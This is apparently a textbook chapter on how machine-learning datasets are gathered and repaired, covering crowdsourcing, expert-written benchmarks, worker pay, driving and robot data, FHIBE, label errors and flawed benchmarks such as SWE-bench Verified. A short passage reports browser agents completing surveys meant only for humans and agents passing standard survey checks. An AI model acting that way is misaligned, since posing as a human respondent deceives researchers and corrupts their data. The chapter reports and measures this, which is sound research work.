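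Odd questions can also help detect chatbot use. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Such clues stop working once workers learn about them, and newer models may answer differently.

Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes the platform's own tools. The first, from May 2025, checks free-text answers for AI-generated text, so it does not cover AI use in multiple-choice answers. Since a few workers account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies. Workers currently face little penalty for using AI. Clients approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 from studies whose instructions were known to forbid AI.

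Researchers often don't know what to do when they find answers written with AI. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowds and 44 had noticed AI use. Of those 44, 57% excluded the answers, 27% kept at least some with a warning label, and 14% kept some without special treatment. Nine of the 155 reported using AI to fill in the survey.

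#### Agents that do the whole task

An AI agent can complete a task without a worker. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The detected cases looked more like old-fashioned scripts than modern AI. The study found that differences between human respondents across platforms affected data quality much more than agents did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) notes that Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that agents could pass standard survey checks, objected that outsiders could not test the detector.

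Some commercial agents refuse to fill in surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three browser agents to complete their survey. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. When the survey asked for human answers only, Anthropic's Claude refused in all 30 attempts, but Perplexity's agent completed seven out of 30. Workers can avoid such refusals by running an open model. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) argues that today's low rates are a poor predictor of future rates because costs are falling. That seems right, since the low rates were measured when agents were expensive and awkward to set up.

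### From crowds to specialists

Language models now do much of the simple labelling that crowd workers once did. As early as 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues cited studies in which models labelled text better than crowd workers. Developers still need people for questions that models get wrong, and those people increasingly need a degree or professional experience. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems, reference answers and marking schemes.

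To build Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited experts without employing them. They invited anyone to submit questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that they offered $5,000 for each of the best 50, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to everyone with an accepted question. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed.

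Contributors had to supply an answer and a full explanation with each question. The submission system first tested the question on several leading models and rejected it if they could solve it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it, which left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions. They published 2,500 and kept others private to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

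Keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps those with wrong official answers, because every model will fail them. Suppose 5 of 100 draft questions have wrong answers and the models solve 80% of the other 95. The filter then keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers have to catch these faulty questions, but reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) were not expected to check a solution if this would take more than five minutes. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the exam's 2,500 public questions and could confirm only 668 without changes.

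*Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) gathered hard passages from 307 contributors at 207 institutions. Contributors supplied a correct translation of each passage and rules for judging other translations. Another contributor who knew both languages reviewed each accepted passage.

### Pay and conditions

Researchers usually set pay by estimating how long a task takes. Xu and Malkin aimed for $15 an hour and paid $1.25 for a survey they expected to take five minutes. The participants they didn't suspect of using AI took a median of 6.2 minutes to answer the questions, or about $12 an hour.

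Workers also spend unpaid time looking for tasks and doing work that clients reject. In 2018, Kotaro Hara and colleagues counted this time when calculating hourly wages from 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Prolific's minimum rate of $8 an hour applies only to time spent on a study.

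Large companies often hire labellers through contractors in poorer countries. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour, according to the report. Some workers said the material had traumatised them. Later that year, *The Washington Post* interviewed 36 freelancers in the Philippines who had worked for Scale AI's platform Remotasks. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments.

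Specialists earn far more. Mercor said in October 2025 that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. Their work is still insecure, because projects can end without notice. Contractors in California have sued Scale AI and Surge AI, alleging that the companies misclassified them as self-employed.

Higher pay may attract more careful workers, but it does not stop them from using chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues found slightly more AI help on better-paid studies, even after accounting for study length. Withholding pay from suspected chatbot users is risky because the evidence is often weak. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 39% rejected submissions and 16% withheld payment. The signs they relied on most were a chatbot-like style and unusually fast answers, yet the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey were typically slower than everyone else. Xu and Malkin paid all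 their participants, including those they suspected.

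## Direct collection by the research team

A research team that makes its own recordings chooses the place, time, instruments and people, whereas a crowd worker's photograph depends on the worker's phone, home and honesty. The team can also ask for consent before recording, and measure things that nobody could label afterwards, such as the calories in a photographed meal. For Nutrition5k, a 2021 dataset of about 5,000 cafeteria dishes, researchers weighed each ingredient as they added it to the plate and calculated the calories from the weights. But every recording costs money, and a team can visit only a limited number of places.

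### From plan to release

Direct collection usually goes through six steps.

1. **Sampling plan.** The team decides which places, times and people it needs, and how many of each. For Ithaca365, a driving dataset, researchers repeatedly drove the same 15 km route in sun, rain and snow, by day and by night. If a model does worse in the snow, a different road can't be the reason.
2. **Ethics approval and consent.** If the data involves people, an ethics committee reviews the plan. Participants then read and sign a form that explains what the team will record, who will receive it and how to withdraw. Hutiri and colleagues found that only a few of the directly collected voice datasets in their review reported an independent ethics review.
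3. **Calibration.** The team measures the position and angle of each sensor and synchronises their clocks, so that it can combine their readings.
4. **Recording.** Staff log the place, time, device and operator, and check the files quickly, because repeating a failed session later is expensive.
5. **Labelling.** Some labels come from the instruments or from the plan itself, as when an actor has been told to sound angry. People or programs add the rest.
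6. **Release.** The team removes faulty recordings, hides the identity of bystanders, sets aside a test set and publishes the data with its documentation.

### Laboratory and open settings

In a laboratory, a team can keep everything constant except what it wants to study. Most of the directly collected voice datasets that Hutiri and colleagues reviewed came from labs, and several teams hired actors, usually to record emotional speech. An actor can say the same sentence angrily and then sadly into the same microphone, so only the voice differs. However, acted anger may be easier to recognise than real anger, and studio recordings lack the background noise of a street or kitchen.

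Recordings from open settings better match the conditions in which people will use the model, but those conditions tend to change together. If a team films one district by day and another by night, it can't tell whether a model fails because of the darkness or the district. Consent is also harder to get, because a team can't collect a signature from every passer-by. In *AIRoA MoMa*, Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of videos from robots in homes, shops and warehouses. Before releasing the videos, they ran a program to detect people and blurred the 8.6% of videos in which its confidence exceeded a set threshold. A lower threshold would catch more bystanders but also blur more videos with nobody in them.

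### The Waymo Open Dataset

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset that Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, recorded on the streets of San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Each vehicle carried five cameras and five lidars, sensors that measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The team selected 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, at ten frames a second, for a total of 230,000 frames but only 6.4 hours of driving.

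The release includes the position and angle of every sensor, and the vehicle's own position at each moment. A program can therefore take a lidar point on a pedestrian and find the pixel that shows the same spot in a camera image. The sensors must also be synchronized. The timing error was between −6 and +7 milliseconds in 99.7% of cases, and a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 10 cm in 7 milliseconds.

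Trained labellers drew a three-dimensional box around every vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign within 75 metres, recording its position, size and the direction it faced. They gave each object a number that stayed the same throughout the scene, and labelled the camera images separately. Other labellers then checked the work. The lidar had measured the distances, so the labellers did not have to guess them as they would with a scraped photograph.

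Waymo's scenes cover 76 km², counting everything within 75 metres of the vehicle's path, compared with 5 km² for nuScenes, a similar dataset. However, they come from only three cities, all places where it rarely snows, and 646 of the 798 training scenes were recorded in daylight.

Sun and colleagues tested how much location matters by training an object detector on scenes from San Francisco, on scenes from the more suburban Phoenix and Mountain View, and on both. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and measure how well the detector finds objects and identifies which way they face.

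| Training scenes | Vehicles in San Francisco | Vehicles in the suburbs | Pedestrians in San Francisco | Pedestrians in the suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 49.2 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 19.9 |
| Suburbs | 42.5 | 44.0 | 29.7 | 20.6 |
| Both | 50.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 25.7 |

Training on scenes from a different place lowered the score for vehicles by about seven points. This is an example of a *domain gap*, where a model performs worse because the data it is used on differs from its training data. For suburban pedestrians, however, the San Francisco scenes were almost as useful as local ones, probably because they contained 2 million labelled pedestrians, compared with 210,000 in the suburban scenes.

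### Effective sample size

Waymo's 230,000 frames were recorded a tenth of a second apart, so they contain much less information than the same number of unrelated frames would. The 12 million three-dimensional boxes mark only about 113,000 objects, each labelled roughly 100 times on average. The 67,000 boxes around cyclists come from just 620 tracked cyclists.

Statisticians have a formula for samples that come in clusters like this. Suppose a dataset has *n* frames from drives of *m* frames each, and any two frames from the same drive have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, frames from one drive are no more alike than frames from different drives. If ρ is 1, every frame in a drive gives the same answer. The effective sample size is

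**n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Suppose a team wants to estimate the average number of pedestrians per frame, and the number in a single frame has variance σ². With *n* independent frames, the variance of the average would be σ²/*n*. But the *m* frames in a drive are correlated. If each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the drive's total is *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent frames. The variance of the overall average grows by the same factor, so the estimate is only as precise as one from *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent frames.

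For 1,000 drives of 200 frames with ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the 200,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,990 independent ones. The table shows what happens if the team changes the plan.

| Plan | Frames | Effective size if ρ = 0.1 | Effective size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drives of 200 frames | 200,000 | 9,570 | 1,990 |
| 1,000 drives of 400 frames | 400,000 | 9,780 | 1,995 |
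| 2,000 drives of 200 frames | 400,000 | 19,140 | 3,980 |
| 10,000 drives of 20 frames | 200,000 | 68,970 | 19,050 |

Doubling the number of drives doubles the effective size of the dataset, but making each drive twice as long adds almost nothing, because the effective size can never exceed the number of drives divided by ρ. If labelling is the main cost, a team should label a few frames from many drives.

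The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that all pairs of frames in a drive are equally alike, although frames one second apart are more alike than frames 15 seconds apart. It also assumes that drives are independent, although two drives down the same street are not. The value of ρ depends on what is being measured, since the weather hardly changes in 20 seconds but the number of pedestrians might. The formula describes how precisely a sample estimates an average, such as a test score, rather than how useful the frames are for training. A model may still learn something from seeing one cyclist from 100 angles, and it needs consecutive frames to learn to track moving objects.

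Correlated frames also affect how a team should split its data. If the team assigned frames to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test frame would have a close copy in the training set. Sun and colleagues kept all the frames from a scene in the same set and took the test scenes from areas they had held back from training.

They also trained the detector on growing shares of the training scenes. Its accuracy on vehicles rose from 29.7 with 10% of the scenes to 46.3 with half and 49.8 with all of them, so adding scenes still helped, though less than before. *STELLAR* (2026) has since trained models on far more data, over 50 million driving examples, but still calls the cost of collecting and labelling driving data on a massive scale prohibitive. Other developers look for unusual events instead of recording more ordinary traffic. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving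 situations, cites a later Waymo release with the same aim.

### Robot demonstrations

The web has many pictures of cups but almost no records of the motor commands that make a robot pick one up. Researchers therefore record their own through *teleoperation*, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer saves the camera images, joint positions and commands. A model then learns to predict the commands from the images.

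Operators can steer a robot in several ways. They can use a gamepad to move one joint or direction at a time, which is slow. They can also move their own hand while holding a virtual reality controller, and software calculates the joint angles that would put the robot's hand in the same place. In a *leader–follower* system, they move a second device, the leader, and the robot copies the angle of each joint. Handheld grippers with cameras can collect data without a robot, but they record only what the hand does.

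Takanami and colleagues chose a leader–follower system rather than a virtual reality controller for 56 identical Toyota robots at eight sites. The robot's arm has only four joints, so software for a virtual reality controller would have had to calculate the movements of the arm, lift and wheels together. After training, operators worked from remote centres. Each task, such as putting a bottle on a shelf, followed a fixed series of steps, and the system logged whether each step succeeded. The robots saved their recordings on board because the wireless connection had been losing frames.

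The team recorded 80,809 hours. It selected 75 tasks, which accounted for about 38,000 of those hours, and kept 15,952 hours for training after quality checks. The public release, with stricter checks and some newer recordings, has 5,025 hours. It contains only successful steps, so it has no failures for a model to learn from. The checks were also applied to each step separately, so only 2.6% of the task attempts in the release are complete from start to finish.

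#### What an hour costs

Recording an hour of demonstrations takes several hours of work. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation needed two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, or 4.3 hours of work per recorded hour. In *LEGS* (2026), one operator took 1.5 hours to record 50 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each, or 3.6 hours of work per recorded hour.

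Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters* gives a vendor's estimate that a US operator paid $28 an hour costs an employer $36 to $40 an hour, including benefits, taxes and equipment. Together, these figures imply a labour cost of roughly $130 to $170 per recorded hour. Wages are lower in many other countries. The labour cost excludes the robots and operator training, which Robotics Center puts at $1,000 to $3,000 per person. *AoE* (2026) estimates that the equipment for one teleoperator costs more than $50,000, compared with $300 to $800 for a handheld gripper and under $20 for a simple mount that holds a phone or action camera the person already owns.

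Rejected recordings raise the cost further. *SiMDex* (2026) left out about half of its raw recordings, mostly from early sessions when the operators were still learning. At that rejection rate, labour would cost about $260 to $340 per usable hour. Changing the scene's appearance means recording everything again, whereas the simulator in *LEGS* could redraw its 50 demonstrations in about six minutes.

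#### How large the collections have become

Public collections have grown about fourteenfold since 2024. In June 2026, Allshire, Singh and colleagues called their ABC-130K the largest open teleoperation dataset (*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, 2026), but Takanami and colleagues released more hours of data five months later. The table combines their figures with those in *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026).

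| Collection | Year | Hours | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 2024 | 350 | Yes |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,976 | Yes |
| ABC-130K | 2026 | 3,553 | Yes |
| AIRoA MoMa 5k | 2026 | 5,025 | Yes |
| Training data for π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence | 2024 | Over 10,000 | No |
| AIRoA MoMa, all recordings | 2026 | 80,809 | No |
| Training data for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 2026 | Over 100,000 | No |

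The Xiaomi figure is for "real-world trajectories", a term that can also cover recordings made without a robot.

#### Many hours in the same few rooms

Like recordings from long drives, these datasets can be less varied than their size suggests. In AIRoA MoMa 5k, two of the five sites supplied 91% of the episodes. Operators' habits can also limit variety. If everyone picks up a mug by its handle, the demonstrations don't show what to do when the handle is out of reach. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 real-world tasks, split each task's 100 demonstrations among four operators to reduce the effect of individual habits. Allshire and colleagues published an anonymous ID for each operator, so users can check whether a model does well only on one person's style.

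Ma and colleagues tested whether variety matters more than having real robot commands. They trained one model on 5,000 hours of robot data and another on 5,000 hours of first-person human video, much of it from the web, with hand movements converted into approximate robot commands. They then trained both models on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The model trained on human video did better, especially on new tasks. As the amount of human video grew from 100 to 5,000 hours, errors on new tasks kept falling, but with robot data they stopped falling. The researchers attribute this to the fixed workstations and scripted tasks in robot datasets.

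The comparison is not entirely even, because the team selected the human video for its variety and pooled the robot data from existing datasets. Both models still needed robot demonstrations in the final stage, so the comparison does not show that teleoperation is unnecessary. Robot data may be most useful in small amounts, for adapting a model to a particular robot after the model has learned from more varied material.

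The results of Takanami and colleagues don't settle how much a large robot dataset helps. A model given extra training on their 15,952 hours of robot data completed 60 of 70 test steps (85.7%). A model without that extra training completed 35 of 42 (83.3%), but it received four times as many updates in the final stage of training.

### FHIBE: consent on a global scale

Sony AI sought both careful consent and participants from around the world for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. The dataset is for testing whether computer vision works equally well for different groups, not for training. Three outside companies recruited the participants, who sent in photographs of themselves, including old ones. Participants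 also reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so annotators didn't have to guess them from faces. Annotators marked body parts and outlined clothing and other features.

#### Consent and pay

An ethics board approved the project before collection began. Everyone who agreed to appear in a picture was an adult and signed a consent form written to meet the GDPR's requirements. Participants had to pass a short English test to show they could understand the terms. The team told recruiters not to reward people for referring friends and to give only technical help during sign-up, so that no one would feel rushed or pressured.

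*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) documents the dataset's purpose and contents for users. The median participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and the team has promised to replace withdrawn images where possible. As with LAION-5B, withdrawn images remain in existing copies of the dataset unless the owners of those copies update them. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders, because blurring only their faces could leave a recognisable tattoo visible.

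The team bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal advice and software. That comes to about $74 for each published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project. In *FHIBE*, an article for Springer Nature, the team says ethical best practice was harder to apply than it had expected.

The team rejected 6,868 images for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, and another 5,855 because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed 3,848 more because the sender might not have been the person pictured. Higher pay for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, may have encouraged some participants to send in strangers' photographs. After these removals, staff searched the web for pictures of 400 randomly chosen participants and found 14 of them online. They removed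 those 14, but if the rate was the same among the participants they didn't check, several dozen more doubtful cases remained.

#### What the benchmark found

Models tended to work best for people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst for older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. The pattern varied between models and tasks. The detailed labels helped explain some gaps. One face detector did worse on people who use the pronoun "he", partly because it performed poorly on bald heads. Programs that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair.

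The labels also helped explain why programs that detect people were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE but for people with lighter skin on FACET, an older benchmark. For one such program, the difference on FHIBE disappeared in images where most of the body was visible, so hidden limbs probably accounted for much of it.

FHIBE has its own biases. Africa supplied 44.7% of the images and Europe 4.4%. Participants usually stood near the camera in the middle of the frame. The images scored lower for visual variety than those in three benchmarks collected without consent, but higher than those in two other datasets collected with consent. Many models also did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, so a good score may overstate how well they would handle messier pictures. Each participant appears in about six images, which reduces the effective sample size. If the correlation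 between images of the same participant (ρ) is 0.5, the 10,318 images are equivalent to about 2,950 independent ones.

#### Direct collection or crowdsourcing?

FHIBE is crowdsourced under the definition of Zhao and colleagues, which depends on membership of the research team, and Xiang and colleagues use that word themselves. The definition of Hutiri and colleagues depends on whether the team or its data collectors know who the contributors are, so the signed forms point to direct collection. But the suspicious images show that the recruiters didn't always know whether the person who had signed a form was the person in the picture, which staff in a studio could have checked by looking.

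## Deriving new datasets from existing ones

Collecting data first-hand is expensive, so many teams prefer to start from data that someone else has already collected. This avoids most of the cost, but the derived dataset usually inherits the mistakes, licence terms and any privacy problems of its parent datasets.

### Six operations

The simplest way to derive a dataset is to take a subset of an existing one. LibriSpeech, from 2015, contains about 1,000 hours of English speech from the audiobook project LibriVox. Its makers used a program to align each recording with the text of the book, cut it into passages of at most 35 seconds and drop passages where the audio didn't match the text. They then ran a speech recogniser on every reader's recordings and ranked the readers by its error rate. The half with the lower error rates went into a "clean" part of the dataset and the rest into "other".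 The recogniser had been trained on Americans reading newspaper articles aloud, so whether a reader was classed as "clean" depended partly on how American they sounded.

Relabelling gives existing instances new labels. For Localized Narratives, a Google dataset from 2020, annotators described aloud 849,000 photographs from four existing datasets while moving a mouse pointer over what they were describing. They then typed out what they had said, and software used the recording to match each typed word to the pointer's position when the annotator said it. Unlike an ordinary caption, the resulting label shows where the annotator was pointing at each word, including words such as "behind" that describe how objects are arranged.

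A team can also add a *modality*, another kind of data such as sound or depth. Localized Narratives also did this by including the annotators' voices. SpokenCOCO was made solely to add speech to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written captions. Mechanical Turk workers read about 600,000 captions aloud so that researchers could train models to connect speech directly with images.

Merging combines several parent datasets into one. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts 450 datasets in the Flan Collection, which developers use to teach language models to follow instructions. Its makers had to rewrite them all in a common format of instructions and answers. Merging can also happen within a single instance, as in WSJ0-2mix, where each recording overlays two people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* to train models to separate voices. *A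 quest through interconnected datasets* (Liem, Taşcılar and Demetriou, 2024) points out that newspaper readings published in 1991 may be a poor substitute for people talking over each other, especially as recordings of real conversations exist.

Translation makes a dataset usable in other languages. Global-MMLU, released in 2024, contains MMLU's exam questions in 42 languages. The Global-MMLU paper found that 28% of the questions it examined depended on culturally sensitive knowledge, mostly about Western countries. Translating a question about US law into Swahili, for example, does not make it a good test of legal knowledge in Kenya.

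The sixth operation is correction. The German Credit dataset, which the University of California, Irvine has hosted since 1994, describes bank customers and whether they were good or bad credit risks. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher named Groemping tracked down the papers on the original data and found that the dataset's documentation had mixed up or misdescribed the codes for eight variables. For example, the code listed as "owns their home" meant "rents". She donated a corrected version in 2019, after researchers had used the faulty one for 25 years.

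Corrections and copying errors leave several versions of a dataset under the same name. Longjohn and colleagues show three versions of Iris, a famous table of flower measurements, whose entries for a few flowers differ. Two papers that report scores on "Iris" may therefore have used different data.

### Wrong labels in test sets

A derived dataset that keeps its parent's labels also keeps any labeling errors. These errors are often tolerable in a training set, because a model can learn the general pattern despite some bad examples, but in a test set they cause correct answers to be scored as mistakes.

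In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten popular datasets for incorrect labels. For each item, a model that had not been trained on it estimated the probability of every possible label. A program then flagged items for which the model strongly favored a label other than the official one. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged item and said whether they saw the official label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a sample of the flagged items. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted the official label. On average, 51% of the items checked were errors by this standard.

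| Dataset | Contents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny pictures in 100 categories | 5.9% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | Photographs in 1,000 categories | 5.8% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.9% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 1.5% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Forum posts | 1.1% |
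| CIFAR-10 | Tiny pictures in 10 categories | 0.5% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, but the method misses errors where the model's prediction did not contradict the label. To see how many, Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to review 1,934 ImageNet pictures, and the experts spent 67 seconds on each instead of the workers' five. They found problems in 16% of the pictures that the method had not flagged, which puts the total for ImageNet closer to 20%. In more than half of these extra cases, two labels both applied. These problems arise because the format allows only one label per picture, as Tsipras and colleagues had also found, and they are less serious than labeling a cat as a dog.

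#### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a model gives the true answer 95% of the time, on every kind of item, and 5% of the labels in the test set are wrong. The model's score is

**a(1 − e) + me**

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, *e* is the share of wrong labels, and *m* is the share of mislabelled items on which the model's answer matches the wrong label. The first part is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. If the model's answers rarely match the wrong labels, *m* is close to zero and the score is about 90%. A perfect model would score only 95%, because 5% of the labels are wrong.

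Wrong labels can lower some models' scores more than others', because a model can learn to repeat them. The training labels usually come from the same process as the test labels and contain the same kinds of mistake. Suppose a second model is right on 93% of the correctly labelled items and repeats 60% of the wrong labels. It scores 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 91.35%, more than the first model, although its true accuracy is at most 90.35%.

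Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 image classifiers. Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the overall ranking. They then ranked the models on only the 1,428 pictures for which the workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large model, fell from first under the official labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

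Part of that reversal may come from how the pictures were chosen. The program flagged pictures for which another model, ResNet-50, predicted a different label from the official one, and the corrected label was the one ResNet-50 had predicted. This favours models that resemble ResNet-50, which rose to second place. The reversal therefore supports the claim that models repeat labelling mistakes more strongly than the claim that small models are more accurate.

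### Corrected benchmarks

Label errors matter more as scores rise. A 5% label error rate hardly affected comparisons between the best models when they got half the questions right, but once they get more than 90% right, many of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

A derived dataset can inherit errors from its source. Anyone who translated MMLU before its answers were checked, for example, copied its wrong answers into every new language. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions, examined 69 with disputed answers, and found that the official answer was wrong in 63. In 61 of the resolved cases, the answer that the models shared was correct. The 63 errors amount to 1.2% of the questions tested, but checking only where models disagree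 with the key misses any question on which both are wrong in the same way. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues had people review MMLU questions directly, counted unclear questions as well as wrong answers, and estimated that 6.5% were faulty.

#### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, from 2023, measures whether a model can repair software. Each problem is a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's developers later fixed. The model is given the report and the code as it was before the fix. Its repair counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that check both that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

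Many of these problems were unfair because the developers had written their tests to check one particular repair, so the tests could reject a different one that worked just as well. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

That review missed a lot. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

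- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the report never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One repair to a mathematics library had fixed three separate faults, and the tests covered all three although the model was told about only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

These 82 or so problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be around 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room for real progress.

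OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated check flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers independently reviewed each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

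A broken task does not always lower the score. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model had trouble solving, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro found some, and the engineers judged overly easy tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, at most 70% were sound, so at least a tenth of all tasks were both broken and passed.

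#### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote for prizes and co-authorship, has gone through several rounds of correction. Scale AI, one of its two organisers, used models with web search to find questions whose answers might be online. People then checked these questions, removed those that were easy to look up and replaced some from a reserve. This protected the exam's difficulty but did not test whether the official answers were right. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. A later review by Zhai and colleagues revised questions instead of only discarding them.

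HLE-Diamond takes a stricter approach, with 1,000 questions instead of the public version's 2,500. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, adopted it in October in place of the full exam.

Scores on the original and corrected versions of a test are not comparable. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, but 20% of the official answers are wrong. The same model would score about 48% on the original version and 60% on the corrected one. The difference could be larger or smaller if the corrected version also removes questions that are unusually hard or easy.

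### When a parent is withdrawn

As with LAION-5B, withdrawing a dataset leaves other people's copies in place, along with any datasets they have built from it.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines what happened to three datasets for recognising faces and people, using 946 papers that cited them or their derivatives. Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M from about ten million web photographs of celebrities and other people. DukeMTMC consisted of video from cameras on Duke University's campus. Both disappeared from their official websites in 2019, after an investigation criticised how their makers had collected the images and how others were using them. The third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, remained available.

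| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Is the original still available? | Yes, from two online archives | Peng and colleagues found no copy |
| Derived datasets found | 8 | 7 |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a sample of about a fifth | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was typical, researchers used the two datasets or their derivatives more than 600 times in 2020. An earlier post by the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal. According to *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020), 116 of them used derived datasets. Removing the original therefore did not remove the versions that most of these papers used.

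Some of these researchers may not have known that anything was wrong. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of the creators of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but not through an official channel, and the dataset's web page just stopped working. Longjohn and colleagues cite a study of six prominent withdrawals, which found that the makers gave no reason for three of them. They recommend leaving a page online that explains the withdrawal and whether people may still use the data.

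Derived datasets can also raise concerns that their parent datasets did not. DukeMTMC was intended for tracking people across several cameras. Another team cropped individual people from the footage to make DukeMTMC-ReID, which tests whether software can recognise the same person again and became much more popular than the original. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, the whole process was automatic. Someone with an ethically doubtful project could therefore make a dataset this way far more cheaply than by filming people. Of the 41 derived datasets that Peng and colleagues analysed, 21 made a new application possible, such as recognising people who wear masks. Seven added labels, among them gender, race and "attractive".

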